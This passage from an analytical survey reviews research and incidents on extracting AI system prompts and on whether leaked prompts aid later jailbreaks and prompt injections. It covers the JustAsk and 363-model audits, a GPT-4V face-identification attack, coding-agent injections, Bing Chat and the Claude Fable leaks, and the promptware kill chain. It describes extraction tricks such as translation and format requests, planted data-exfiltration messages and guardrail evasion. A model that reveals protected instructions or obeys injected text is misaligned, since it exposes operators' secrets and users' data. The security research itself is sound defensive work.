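With three attempts, the plain request did better than either alternative. The other methods kept improving with more attempts, but the plain request did not, presumably because the model kept giving much the same reply. So the techniques helped an attacker who had enough attempts, but the plain request had already recovered most of the substance. It is hard to know how much the step from 0.80 to 0.89 would matter in practice, since it could be a few changes of wording or a missing rule.

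A further test on six other models compared the full method with the same agent without the set of techniques. The full method scored higher on five models and lower on one, Mistral Large, with an average change of +10.6%. The biggest gain was on Llama 4 Scout, from 0.73 to 0.92. With only three runs per model, several of the smaller differences are within the normal variation between runs.

#### The 41-model campaign

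JustAsk extracted system prompts from all 41 commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tried in January 2026. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. A single request to the model to look at its own instructions was enough for 33 of them, while the other eight, mainly GPT models, needed several turns. Extraction took an average of 4.8 turns for closed models, 2.4 for open-weight models and 1.3 for community fine-tunes.

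These figures aren't reliable enough to be strong evidence that most models need no elaborate bypass, because of how Zheng and colleagues decided that an extraction had succeeded. They didn't know the true prompts for most of the models, so they counted an extraction as successful if its consistency score was at least 0.7. This score averages how similar the replies are when the agent repeats a technique and how similar they are when it uses different techniques.

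This score measures agreement between a model's replies, not their accuracy, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gives the same false answer every time would score highly. This is a real concern because 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one under any technique.

The quality of the recovered text is another reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues classed only one model's recovery, Grok's, as verbatim (2%). Another 29% were detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% were weak, with little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. Almost any chat model could write text like the weak recoveries from its training. A model reached through an interface like OpenRouter may not even have a hidden system prompt to extract.

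Zheng and colleagues checked the consistency score where they could. They compared their extraction of Grok's prompt with the version its developer had published and got a similarity of 0.89. For one of Claude Code's subagents, they got 0.94 against text that other people had recovered from the software itself. In a controlled test with known prompts, the consistency score had a correlation of 0.94 with true similarity. The score therefore probably works when the model has a real prompt to describe, but none of these checks covered a model that has no prompt or one that consistently makes its prompt up.

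The 41-model result therefore shows that nearly all of these models will give consistent descriptions of their instructions, most of them after one request, but not that all 41 revealed secret instructions. The known-prompt tests are better evidence that plain requests work. Zheng and colleagues also found that adding a simple secrecy instruction made only a small difference.

### A leak that nobody asked for

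An attempted jailbreak can also cause disclosure when it doesn't ask for the system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) came across this in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* while comparing ways to stop a model from writing in a certain style, such as all capital letters. One way was a system prompt that told the model not to do it. They attacked each defence, in some cases with many-shot jailbreaking, filling the input with up to 200 examples of an assistant breaking the rule.

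When the protective prompt came before the user's message, as it does in most applications, it became much less effective as the number of examples grew. It held up better when it came after the message, but then the model tended to repeat it. The one sample reply printed, from the open model Gemma-3-27B, restates the rule about capital letters before turning to the user's question.

In this example the jailbreak seems to have failed. The model explained that it would not write in capitals and mostly kept to that. The researchers describe the repetition as the model talking to itself, which reinforces the rule. So the model disclosed the rule because it was trying to obey it under pressure, not because it stopped refusing. The shop assistant could similarly reveal a discount rule by citing it when declining a request.

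They call this behaviour common when the protective prompt comes last, but they didn't measure how often it occurred. The prompts also contained no instruction to keep them secret. The behaviour may be a side effect of one kind of defence, but the finding is not an estimate of how often jailbreaks cause leaks.

### The 2026 audit

In the largest test on recent models, Serpa and colleagues extracted a planted secret from 296 of 363 models. Unlike most of the JustAsk campaign, this test had a known answer. Each system prompt contained the same random 16-character code and an explicit order never to reveal it in any form, including translations, riddles and games. An extraction counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply, which excluded partial and encoded leaks.

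The attacker was an AI agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a human researcher steered it much of the time. The target models came from OpenRouter's catalogue as of October 6, 2026. Seventeen were unreachable or couldn't reply in text, and another 50 replied but never revealed the code. The agent got the code from about 86% of the models it could properly test.

Most captures took a single message, and the successful techniques were fairly mild. Requests to translate the instructions into French accounted for 116 captures, and requests to rewrite them in simpler English accounted for another 67. These requests treat the system prompt as ordinary text to translate or rewrite, and the code appears in the result. They are refusal bypasses by the broad definition, assuming the models would have refused to state the code if asked directly.

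The audit can't confirm that assumption. The agent's first attempt on every model was already a translation request, so the audit doesn't show how many models would have revealed the code if simply asked. It also can't rank the techniques. The agent moved on once a model revealed the code, so it tried each later technique only on the models that had resisted the earlier ones. French looks like the most effective language largely because the agent tried it first.

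The agent tried two more elaborate methods, a jailbreak persona and forged system messages, on the remaining 50 models and captured nothing in 99 conversations. All the methods in this final stage together produced one capture in about 2,700 conversations. These results are weak evidence of how well the same methods would have worked on easier models, but they are consistent with the failure of older persona methods in the custom GPT study.

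Most of the newest models from the leading companies, such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, did not reveal the code. Slightly older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did. This looks like a real improvement in how well frontier models protect secret information when instructed to. The result resembles that for GPT-4-1106 in Raccoon, where the refusal was strong enough that combining techniques made little difference.

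The trend has exceptions. GPT-5 resisted, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not. Hermes 3 405B, built on a model from 2024, also resisted. Some of this could be luck, since Serpa and colleagues didn't repeat each technique on each model, and another run might have given different results.

A capture shows that a model put a user's request above an explicit system instruction at least once. It doesn't show how often the model would do so, or that related models would do the same. The code was a meaningless string, and a model might guard it better if the system prompt called it a customer's card number or a password. Nobody has yet repeated the audit with secrets of that kind.

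Their caution about the other 50 models is just as important for a developer. Those models resisted the techniques one agent happened to try, mostly in single chat messages. The audit didn't cover instructions hidden in documents or tool results, which many attacks on agents use.

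## What a disclosed prompt adds to a later jailbreak

A leaked system prompt can make a later jailbreak easier, but researchers have tested this less often than whether a jailbreak helps extract the prompt. The most direct test, from 2023, found a large effect for one model on one task. Later studies of rather different systems found smaller effects or didn't isolate the effect of the leak. How much a leak could help also depends on what the prompt contains. An attacker can use a leaked access key without any jailbreak, while a list of an application's rules is useful mainly for breaking them.

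### What leaked prompts contain

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 public applications for prompt leaks. They took 200 from each of six platforms where outside developers publish applications: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and the agent platforms of ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They tried extraction queries already circulating online on each application, repeating each query ten times.

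Of the applications tested, 1,064 (89%) leaked their system prompts. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% by platform, though the paper doesn't identify which platform had which rate. According to Serpa and colleagues, Ogundoyin and colleagues had found a similar rate in 2025, with 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to extraction.

Most developers don't publish their prompts, so Yang and colleagues needed a way to tell real leaks from invented ones. If a developer had left contact details, the researchers asked the developer to confirm the text. Otherwise, they counted it as a leak only if the same query produced text with a consistent meaning in at least seven of ten repeats and two researchers then independently agreed that it was a leak.

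The second method has the same weakness as the consistency score in the JustAsk campaign. The risk is probably smaller here, because an application on one of these platforms normally has a system prompt to copy. At least some of the leaked text was real. One popular travel-planning application revealed a key for a mapping service, and its developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 1,064 leaks a developer confirmed.

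About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions meant to prevent leaks, such as an order never to reveal the prompt. The paper doesn't report how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had them. Even if all 136 did, about 80% of the applications with such instructions would still have leaked.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the leaked text by type. The shares in the table below are theirs, and the last two columns are partly inference.

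| Content | Share of leaking applications | Possible use in a later bypass | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core task and operating rules | 100% | Shows the application's own restrictions and any exceptions | Lets a competitor copy the application |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and inputs | 5.1% | Lets an attacker refer to real tools in a planted instruction | Reveals how the application works inside |
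| Knowledge base content | 4.7% | Little | Exposes private documents |
| Developer's personal details | 2.9% | Little, though they could make a false claim of authority more convincing | Exposes names, phone numbers and home addresses |
| Access secrets, such as keys for other services | 1.6% | None needed | Lets a thief use the developer's accounts |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | Shows what the model refuses and under what conditions | Little |

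The last row is the most obviously useful to someone planning a jailbreak, and the rarest. It covers eight or nine applications, mostly on one platform, whose leaked text included the platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections. Yang and colleagues argue that such rules would let attackers target the conditions for refusal, but they didn't test this.

However, the 0.8% figure understates how often an attacker can learn something about refusals from a leak. Every leaked prompt contained operating rules, and the shop assistant's discount threshold would count as one, as would any exception for staff or regular customers. A customer who wants a forbidden discount could then claim to be a regular. The secrecy instruction is less useful because it has already failed by the time the attacker reads it. Its wording might still help the attacker extract the prompt again after the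 developer changes it, or attack another application that uses the same wording.

Disclosing access secrets does a different kind of harm, because someone with the mapping key can run up charges on the developer's account without sending another message to the model. This seems much worse than most of what a better-informed jailbreak could do to a travel planner.

The online game *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily using a secret can be confused with jailbreaking. Players wrote prompts to protect imaginary bank accounts, and the model was supposed to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Players often wrote the code into the prompt, so attackers learned to extract the prompt first and then enter the code, which the model was supposed to accept.

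The second step succeeds because the model has received the right code and follows its instructions, so it isn't a jailbreak. Toyer and colleagues therefore measured extraction separately from hijacking, in which a player gets access without the code. They didn't measure whether players who had read a protective prompt became better at hijacking it. Their published data might help answer this, because it covers more than 126,000 attacks, with timestamps and a number for each player.

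The study by Yang and colleagues has a similar gap. They acknowledge that their measures of how closely leaked text matches the original don't capture how useful it is to an attacker, and they suggest testing whether extracted prompts help with specific later tasks. The platforms' responses don't settle the question either. All six acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu formally rated them, both as medium severity.

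### The GPT-4V study

The closest thing to a direct test is an early study of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to make the model name the celebrities in 100 photographs, which it normally refused to do. They extracted its system prompt, then had a GPT-4 model use the prompt to write requests that might get past the refusal and revise them when they failed.

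They compared these requests with a plain question and with a standard bypass that combined two techniques from *Jailbroken*: dictating a cooperative opening and forbidding the usual refusal phrases. They also tried improving the derived requests by hand. An attack counted as successful if the model gave any real person's name, so the table shows separately how often the name was correct.

| Request | English: any name | English: right name | Chinese: any name | Chinese: right name | Thai: any name | Thai: right name |
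|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard bypass | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Derived from the leaked prompt | 59% | 52% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Derived, with manual changes | 99% | 95% | 82% | 65% | 54% | 31% |

The rise from 0% to 59% in English is not strong evidence on its own that the leak helped, because the standard bypass was one fixed text, while the derived requests came from a process that could use failed attempts to improve later ones. An attacker who revised requests the same way without the leaked prompt might also have done well.

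Wu, Li and colleagues checked this by running the process again without the system prompt, for up to two rounds. The process never produced a working request without the prompt, compared with 12% of the time in one round and 27% within two when it had the prompt.

This is close to the comparison needed to support the claim, and the result makes it more likely that the leak helped. But two rounds is a very short test. It can't distinguish an attacker who needs ten rounds without the leak from one who could never succeed, so a defender can't tell whether keeping the prompt secret stops the attack or only delays it a little.

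The paper also doesn't report how many times the researchers ran the process without the prompt. If the leak made no difference and each run had a 27% chance of success, five runs in a row would fail about 21% of the time, and ten about 4% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives the two-round success rate as 39%, which would lower the chance of five straight failures to about 8%.) A handful of failed runs would therefore be only weak evidence that the leak made a difference, though a few dozen would be strong evidence.

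Another problem is that the process began by looking for weaknesses in the system prompt, so the model had little to work on without one. A fairer comparison would have given it something an outsider could have written, such as a plain description of what GPT-4V refuses to do with photographs. If that had worked equally well, the attacker would have needed a good idea of the rules but not the leaked prompt.

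Wu, Li and colleagues found that a paraphrase of the system prompt could also get past the refusal, and they suggest that understanding the prompt's meaning may be enough. A filter that blocks only word-for-word copies would still let the useful part out. The finding also suggests that a good guess at the prompt might give an attacker some of the benefit of a leaked one.

The 59% figure seems to describe how well the successful requests worked across the photographs, rather than how often the process found one. The paper reports a 27% chance of producing such a request within two rounds, and an average success rate of 63% for the requests produced. An attacker starting from a leaked prompt would first have to produce a request, which could then still fail.

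#### The manual changes

The 99% is much weaker evidence about leaks than the 59%, because the researchers never tested the manual changes without the leaked material. Those changes added an invented scenario and the two techniques from the standard bypass. The two techniques scored 0% when used alone, so the extra success came from the scenario, the leaked material, or some combination of them.

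The results in the other languages make this gap more serious. In Thai, the derived requests never got a name, but adding the manual changes raised the success rate to 54%. In Chinese, the rate rose from 5% to 82%, and all the names the model gave before the changes were wrong. These figures fit two explanations. The manual changes alone may have produced the successes in Thai and would have worked equally well without a leak, or the leaked material may have helped only once the manual changes had weakened the refusal.

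The researchers translated their English requests into Chinese and Thai, so some of the drop could come from the translation. An attacker who began with the leaked prompt and worked in Thai throughout might have done better. The leaked text on its own had a large effect in only one of the three languages.

#### Where the refusal came from

A leaked prompt may be particularly useful to an attacker who wants a model to identify faces. Wu, Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V seemed to give its complete system prompt only when the conversation included an image, which suggests that some of the hidden text concerned images. If that text included the rule against identifying people, the leak showed the attacker the rule behind the refusal. The task would then be more like getting the forbidden discount from the shop assistant than like getting instructions for a bomb.

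The same researchers tested how much this kind of refusal can depend on a system prompt in LLaVA, an open model. They asked it directly to identify people, first with its ordinary system prompt and then with one written to produce safe answers. The safer prompt cut the success rate of these requests from 44.7% to 4.1% on one version of the model, but only from 76.5% to 63.5% on another. A system prompt can therefore account for nearly all of a refusal or very little of it, depending on the model.

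The GPT-4V study covered one kind of refusal in one model, so it doesn't test whether a leak helps less against a refusal that comes from training. Its experiments also ended before October 20, 2023, and models have changed a lot since then.

### Attackers who know the guardrail's rules

A much newer test gave attackers information about a guardrail instead of the model's own instructions. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a system at Uber that checks messages against a list of purposes the agent is allowed to serve. They had six models attack it, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and varied how much the attackers knew:

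- the general architecture
- the exact model behind the guardrail and the structure of its prompt
- the list of allowed purposes, word for word

The attackers could retry over several turns if their first attempt failed. The word-for-word list helped them most. Even with it, the guardrail blocked over 85% of the attacks from the most capable attacker, compared with at least 90% in all other conditions. Knowing the exact model gave no further advantage to attackers who already knew there was a guardrail.

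This is good evidence that disclosure didn't make the guardrail collapse, but weaker evidence of how much the list helped attackers, because both figures are only lower bounds. The results Pal and colleagues report would fit a rise in the share of attacks getting through from 9% to 14%, or from 2% to 14%. They also don't give the number of attacks.

The list probably helps an attacker by showing how to make a forbidden request look like a permitted one. But much of it would be easy to guess. Anyone can work out that a ride-booking assistant lets people book and cancel rides, so a leak would add mainly the exact wording and the less obvious entries. This could be one reason the guardrail held up fairly well. A leak would add more if it revealed a rule that outsiders couldn't guess, such as an exception the shopkeeper makes for certain customers.

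Another problem was that the attacker models refused to write 17% to 71% of the first-turn attacks because of their own safety training. Pal and colleagues call this a notable limitation but don't explain how they counted the refusals. If they counted them as blocked attacks, the guardrail looks stronger than it is. A person, or a model without such training, would have no reason to refuse.

Blocking 85% of attacks is also less reassuring when an attacker can try again. The chance that a later attempt succeeds depends on how much it differs from the first, so one can't simply multiply the probabilities. But an attacker who keeps trying and gets through about one time in seven may not need many attempts.

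The two studies tested different targets, so they don't show that the effect shrank from large in 2023 to small in 2026. In the GPT-4V study, the attackers learned the instructions of the model they were trying to jailbreak, while at Uber they learned the rules of a separate classifier that only allows or blocks a message. Such a classifier may be harder to manipulate even when the attacker knows its rules. Repeating the GPT-4V comparison on a current frontier model would show how much has changed, but nobody seems to have done so.

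Other hidden information can also help an attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that automated attacks were stronger when the attacker could see the defending model's reasoning. This is plausible because the reasoning can show why an attempt failed, which helps the attacker correct the next one. A leaked system prompt doesn't provide this feedback, since it stays the same after each failed attempt. An attacker with both could compare a rule in the prompt with how the model interprets it, but attackers in the Uber test could not see the model's reasoning.

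### Small details and wrong guesses

Even a minor detail can make a false message more convincing. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) attacked a fictional banking agent running on GPT-4o. In the data the agent read, they planted messages that claimed to come from the user and told it to send the customer's personal details to the attacker. They varied whether the messages used the right names for the user and the model.

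| Names in the planted message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12.7% |
| Wrong user | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 11.1% |
| Right model | 14.3% |
| Right user | 15.8% |
| Both right | 16.8% |

Getting both names right raised the success rate by 4.1 percentage points, about a third of the original rate. The pattern makes sense, but it probably comes from a small number of cases. The study's first experiments paired 16 banking tasks with four planted requests, giving 64 combinations per model. If this comparison used the same combinations, 4.1 points would be only two or three extra successes. The paper gives no margin of error for the increase.

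These names aren't a system prompt, and an attacker could often learn them elsewhere, since many companies say which model they use and a user's name is rarely much of a secret. The study is useful because it changes one small piece of knowledge at a time and keeps the rest of the attack the same. A leaked prompt usually gives an attacker many pieces at once, and it would help to know which of them matter.

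Each wrong guess lowered the success rate by about 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. If the effect is real, an attacker who relies on a false extraction may do worse than one who has no information, because a prompt the model invented could lead the attacker to look for tools or exceptions that don't exist.

### Tailored attacks on coding agents

In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) extracted the instructions of six coding agents, including Cursor and Claude Code, and used them to tailor a prompt injection that would make an agent run a harmful command. They did not test how much the extracted instructions helped the attack.

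When every user of a product gets the same instructions, an attacker can extract them on their own computer. The company would then have little chance of noticing anything unusual in the victim's account before the second attack. One successful extraction could also be used against every other user of the same version, an advantage that an attack on a single custom chatbot doesn't have.

With older versions of the agents, the tailored attack succeeded at least 80% of the time in 15 of the 25 agent-model combinations. Xie and colleagues call the extraction a prerequisite, but they don't report trying the attack without it. The tailoring was also fairly light, as all six agents received essentially the same attack with changes to tool names, formatting and some wording.

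The same content failed completely in most of the 25 combinations when it was delivered through a simpler, one-step injection, so the leaked details weren't enough for a reliable attack. They may still have been necessary, because a command has to name a tool that the agent has, but an attacker might find that name in public documentation or guess it.

The leaks also revealed that the instructions for two of the agents, Trae and Cline, restricted how they ran commands, for example by requiring the user to confirm commands from outside sources. Cursor's instructions had no comparable rule. With GPT-5 as the model, the attack succeeded in 20% of attempts on Trae and on Cline, but in 90% of attempts on Cursor. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the rules.

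If they are right, the rules helped even though the attackers had read them and could adapt the wording of their attacks. The evidence is thin, since each figure comes from at most ten attempts and the agents differ in other ways. The gap was also much smaller with other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on Trae and Cline and 90% on Cursor. Still, a rule can be worth having even if an attacker knows about it, at least when the model follows it well.

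The attack worked far less often on newer releases of some agents. It never worked on the latest Claude Code with the two newer models tested, and it worked at most 30% of the time on the latest Cursor with any of the newer models. But it still worked every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger refusals in some models and to a change in how Cursor and Claude Code present outside tools to the model, neither of which depends on keeping the system prompt secret.

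## Documented incidents and the order of their steps

In some of the five public cases in the table, disclosure of the hidden instructions was the last step, while in others it came first or may not have required getting past a refusal. None of the five clearly followed the simplest order for a combined attack, in which the attacker gets past a refusal, reads the hidden instructions and then uses them to do further harm.

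| System and date | What came out | Was there a refusal to overcome? | What followed | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot (February 2023) | Its rules and internal codename | Yes | No known attack that used the rules | Microsoft said the rules were real |
| EmailGPT, an email-writing assistant (CVE-2024-5184, June 2024) | Its system prompt | Unclear | Possible misuse of the service | A security firm's advisory |
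| Windsurf, a coding agent (probably August 2025) | Instructions about its tools | Unclear | Possible theft of configuration files | A public vulnerability report |
| A company's support assistant (November 2026) | Agents, tools, classifier output and internal procedures, but not the system prompt | Yes, for direct questions | Testers collected more internal documents | The testers' own report |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Reportedly 953,659 characters of instructions | Unknown | A harmless demonstration | No reported confirmation from Anthropic |

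### Disclosure as the last step

Bing Chat is the best-confirmed case. Within days of its launch, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to reveal its rules and its codename, Sydney. The rules told the chatbot to keep both secret, so Liu had to get past a refusal. Bing Chat declined to ignore its instructions and called them confidential, but then quoted their opening line, much like the answers in Franco's tests that opened as refusals. A second student obtained a similar list, and Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

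The attack seems to have ended there. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists two other attacks on Bing Chat, demonstrated in February and June 2023, in which a poisoned web page made the chatbot send out private data. There is no sign that those attacks depended on knowing the chatbot's rules.

### Disclosure before the attack

The Windsurf case is better evidence that a leak can help a later attack. According to Yang and colleagues, attackers could use what the leaked prompt showed about the agent's logic to abuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses. They could then send out configuration files, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

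The system prompt leaked first here, and there may have been no jailbreak. If the agent would open any address without asking the user, the attacker had no refusal to overcome. The leak helped the attacker find an existing weakness. Yang and colleagues give only a one-sentence summary of someone else's report, so it's hard to tell whether an attacker could have found the same weakness just by using the product.

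Brodt and colleagues also list a Windsurf flaw from August 2025. Malicious instructions hidden in source code entered the agent's long-term memory and made it keep sending out data in later sessions. This may be a separate flaw, and their account doesn't mention a leaked prompt.

The email assistant's vulnerability is listed as CVE-2024-5184 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The original advisory, from the security firm Synopsys, presented leaking the system prompt and running unwanted instructions as two things an attacker could do, separately or together. It didn't show that the first helped with the second, and it described what was possible, not an attack on real users. Yang and colleagues' account reads more like the full sequence. They write that an attacker could make the assistant expose its system prompt and bypass its execution controls, which led to unintended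 data disclosure.

### A support assistant that kept its prompt

An assistant can protect its system prompt and still leak a lot of other information. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test that the security company Quarkslab ran on a customer's support assistant in pre-production. The system prompt stayed hidden through more than 200 attempts.

The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself, sometimes through disguised wording or role-play, and none of them extracted anything. The testers then tried requests that specified a format for the answer, and attempt 131 produced the first leak. The assistant later revealed its agents, its tools and the inputs it sent them, the output of its safety classifier, and procedures written for support staff.

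By the broad definition this was a refusal bypass, because the assistant gave out information it had refused to give when asked directly. But the refusal may never have been triggered, since a request for a format doesn't look like a question about the assistant. El Yadini argues that a secrecy rule in a system prompt makes the model check the question and not the answer, and recommends filtering the output instead.

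The disclosure was itself the harm. Once the testers had a method that worked, a small script was enough to collect the knowledge base subject by subject, with no second bypass. They had also learned something useful before any bypass, because the assistant's answers carried identifiers whose prefix showed which software framework the developers had used.

A test that looked only for the text of the system prompt would have recorded no leaks here, as would any test that stopped after 100 attempts.

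The customer is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the original findings. El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a simplified copy, a fictional health insurer's assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, because Quarkslab didn't know which model the customer used. El Yadini warns that the copy shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeded. In the original test, the team repeated promising requests in fresh sessions until they worked reliably, which makes it less likely that the assistant had invented its answers.

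### The Claude Fable leaks

The Claude Fable 5.2 leak is by far the largest of the five, but weak evidence about refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the launch to November 9, 2026. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), reports that the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted the model's system prompt and tool definitions just over two hours later.

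The article says that Pliny broke into Claude Code but doesn't explain how. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends its instructions to the model from there, so a user can record them without asking the model for anything. If Pliny did that, the leak required neither a jailbreak nor an extraction query. The leak therefore doesn't conflict with the audit by Serpa and colleagues, in which the previous version, Fable 5.1, never revealed its planted secret.

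#### Comparing the leaked and published texts

Anthropic also publishes a system prompt for each model. According to 新智元, the published text for Fable 5.2 has 31,881 characters, which makes the leaked text about 30 times as long. The two texts probably belong to different products, so the difference in length is weak evidence that Anthropic published only about 3% of the prompt.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the page for the previous version, describes the published text as the core system prompt for claude.ai and the iOS and Android apps. An earlier page, Anthropic's *System Prompts*, says that the published updates don't apply to the API. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork. The scope doesn't seem to have changed for Fable 5.2.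 Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the day of the launch, still refers to a web, mobile or desktop chat interface.

The leaked text may not have come from Claude Code. According to the article, the text includes instructions for booking restaurants by phone, filing expense claims and renewing prescriptions, which would be odd in a coding tool. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to Pliny's post and gives a similar length for the text, but doesn't name a product.

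Even if the leaked text came from the chat application, comparing its full length with the text Anthropic publishes would be misleading. About 330,000 of the leaked characters define 128 tools, and about 428,000 are manuals for 44 built-in skills. The remaining 196,000 or so cover behaviour, memory and safety. That part is the closest match to the published text and is about six times as long, not 30 times.

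The application probably loads many of the manuals only when needed, so the model may not process the whole text in every conversation. At roughly four characters per token, the full text would take up about 240,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of the model's context window (the most text it can process at once).

新智元's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reported a similar comparison after the Fable 5.1 leak in September 2026: more than 275,000 leaked characters against about 27,000 published ones. It quoted Pliny as saying that Anthropic had published only 10%. The leaked text again included memory rules and definitions of 46 tools.

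Willison learned about some of the unpublished text by asking the model ordinary questions. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations, so Willison asked about the tool. The model described rules for using it, with no sign of a refusal. It then described blocks of text that the application adds after the core prompt for particular features and tools. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits the reported contents of the leak.

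#### What followed the leaks

About an hour after the Fable 5.2 leak, Pliny put a harmless sentence about turtles in a hidden tag that the web application attaches to each message. Claude said twice that it had received a blank message, but when Pliny asked it to guess an animal, it answered correctly. This is a single anecdote, and Pliny wrote the hidden text himself, so Claude did not reveal Anthropic's instructions. It does show how a model might deny seeing hidden text and then reveal its contents.

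The leaked rules could help an attacker plan, though perhaps not by much. According to the article, Claude must refuse to transfer money, trade shares or enter real passwords even with the user's permission, and must ignore messages claiming that Anthropic has lifted its limits. An attacker who read this would know which approaches to avoid, but wouldn't learn of an exception to exploit.

The order was different for the original Fable 5 in June 2026. AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* reports that the text ran to 1,585 lines and that a thread about jailbreaking the model appeared the day after the leak. One would expect this order if the leak helped with the jailbreak, but the dates alone can't show that it did, and people don't always publish discoveries in the order they make them.

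### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain lists the stages of an attack so that security teams can work out where they could stop it. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues proposed one for attacks on applications built on language models. They call these attacks "promptware" because the malicious text behaves like malware. They then looked for each stage in 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and the last column of the table shows the number of cases in which they found it.

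| Stage | What happens | Cases (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (prompt injection) | The attacker's text reaches the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | The model does something it would otherwise refuse to do | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The malicious text gets the model to find out what files and tools it can use | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | 17 |
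| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions remotely | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, agents or systems | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data | 36 |

The paper treats injection and jailbreaking as separate stages and defines injection more narrowly than usual. An injection is complete once the attacker's text reaches the model, whether or not the model obeys it. Jailbreaking, in the broad sense, comes next. If the attacker wants something the model would do anyway, injection alone may be enough.

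The count of 33 probably overstates how often attackers had to overcome a refusal. In some cases, Brodt and colleagues count it as jailbreaking when an application automatically used a tool or retrieved a poisoned document. It isn't clear that the model would have refused anything in those cases.

Brodt and colleagues don't give system prompt disclosure its own stage. The closest stage is reconnaissance, which comes first in conventional hacking because attackers study a target before they break in. Brodt and colleagues put it third because they use the term for something the malicious text does after it reaches the model. They call the stage optional because attackers usually design an attack for a particular application in advance.

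But an attacker has to learn about that application somehow, and can do so by extracting its system prompt. The Windsurf attacker would reverse the order in the chain by studying the leaked instructions before injecting malicious text, and might skip the jailbreak. The paper's coding has no category for such preparation, so its single case of reconnaissance is not evidence that attackers rarely use leaked prompts.

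The other cases fit the chain only in part. The Bing Chat attack went through the first two stages, and its objective was disclosure. In the support assistant case, reconnaissance and the objective were the same step, because the testers wanted the internal information itself. If Pliny copied the Fable 5.2 prompt from Claude Code's own traffic, that leak falls outside the chain, because no malicious text reached the model. The advisory on the email assistant doesn't describe a sequence, so that case can't be used to test the order.

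Brodt and colleagues also report that attacks have become longer. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. The 2023 sample is tiny, and the authors picked prominent cases. Much of the growth comes from persistence and lateral movement, which require an application with memory or connections to other systems. The trend may therefore reflect changes in what applications can do more than changes in attackers' skill, and it has little bearing on whether disclosure helps.

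These mismatches don't refute the framework, because Brodt and colleagues don't claim that it covers every attack. They say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they call the chain a tool for structured thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". That flexibility makes it more useful as a checklist than as a prediction of what an attacker will do next. A developer who treated a jailbreak attempt as the first warning sign could miss an attacker who had already read the instructions on another computer.

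## Defences that protect the prompt's text

The easiest way to protect a system prompt is to add a line telling the model not to reveal it. This helps a lot on some models and hardly at all on others. About half of the leaking applications in the survey by Yang and colleagues already had such a line. More elaborate methods protect the text better, but most of them need access to the model's internals or make the application perform worse.

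### Telling the model to keep the secret

Zheng and colleagues tested protective instructions against JustAsk, their extraction agent, on four frontier models with system prompts they knew. They ran each model with no protective instruction, with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a long instruction that described known attacks and how to respond to them.

The simple instruction cut the average similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt by 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676. The long one cut it by 18.4%, to 0.587. The simple instruction helped most on Grok 4.1 Fast (0.790 to 0.682), but on Claude Opus 4.5 the score rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. The long instruction might help less in practice, because the attacks it described seem to be much the same ones that the agent uses.

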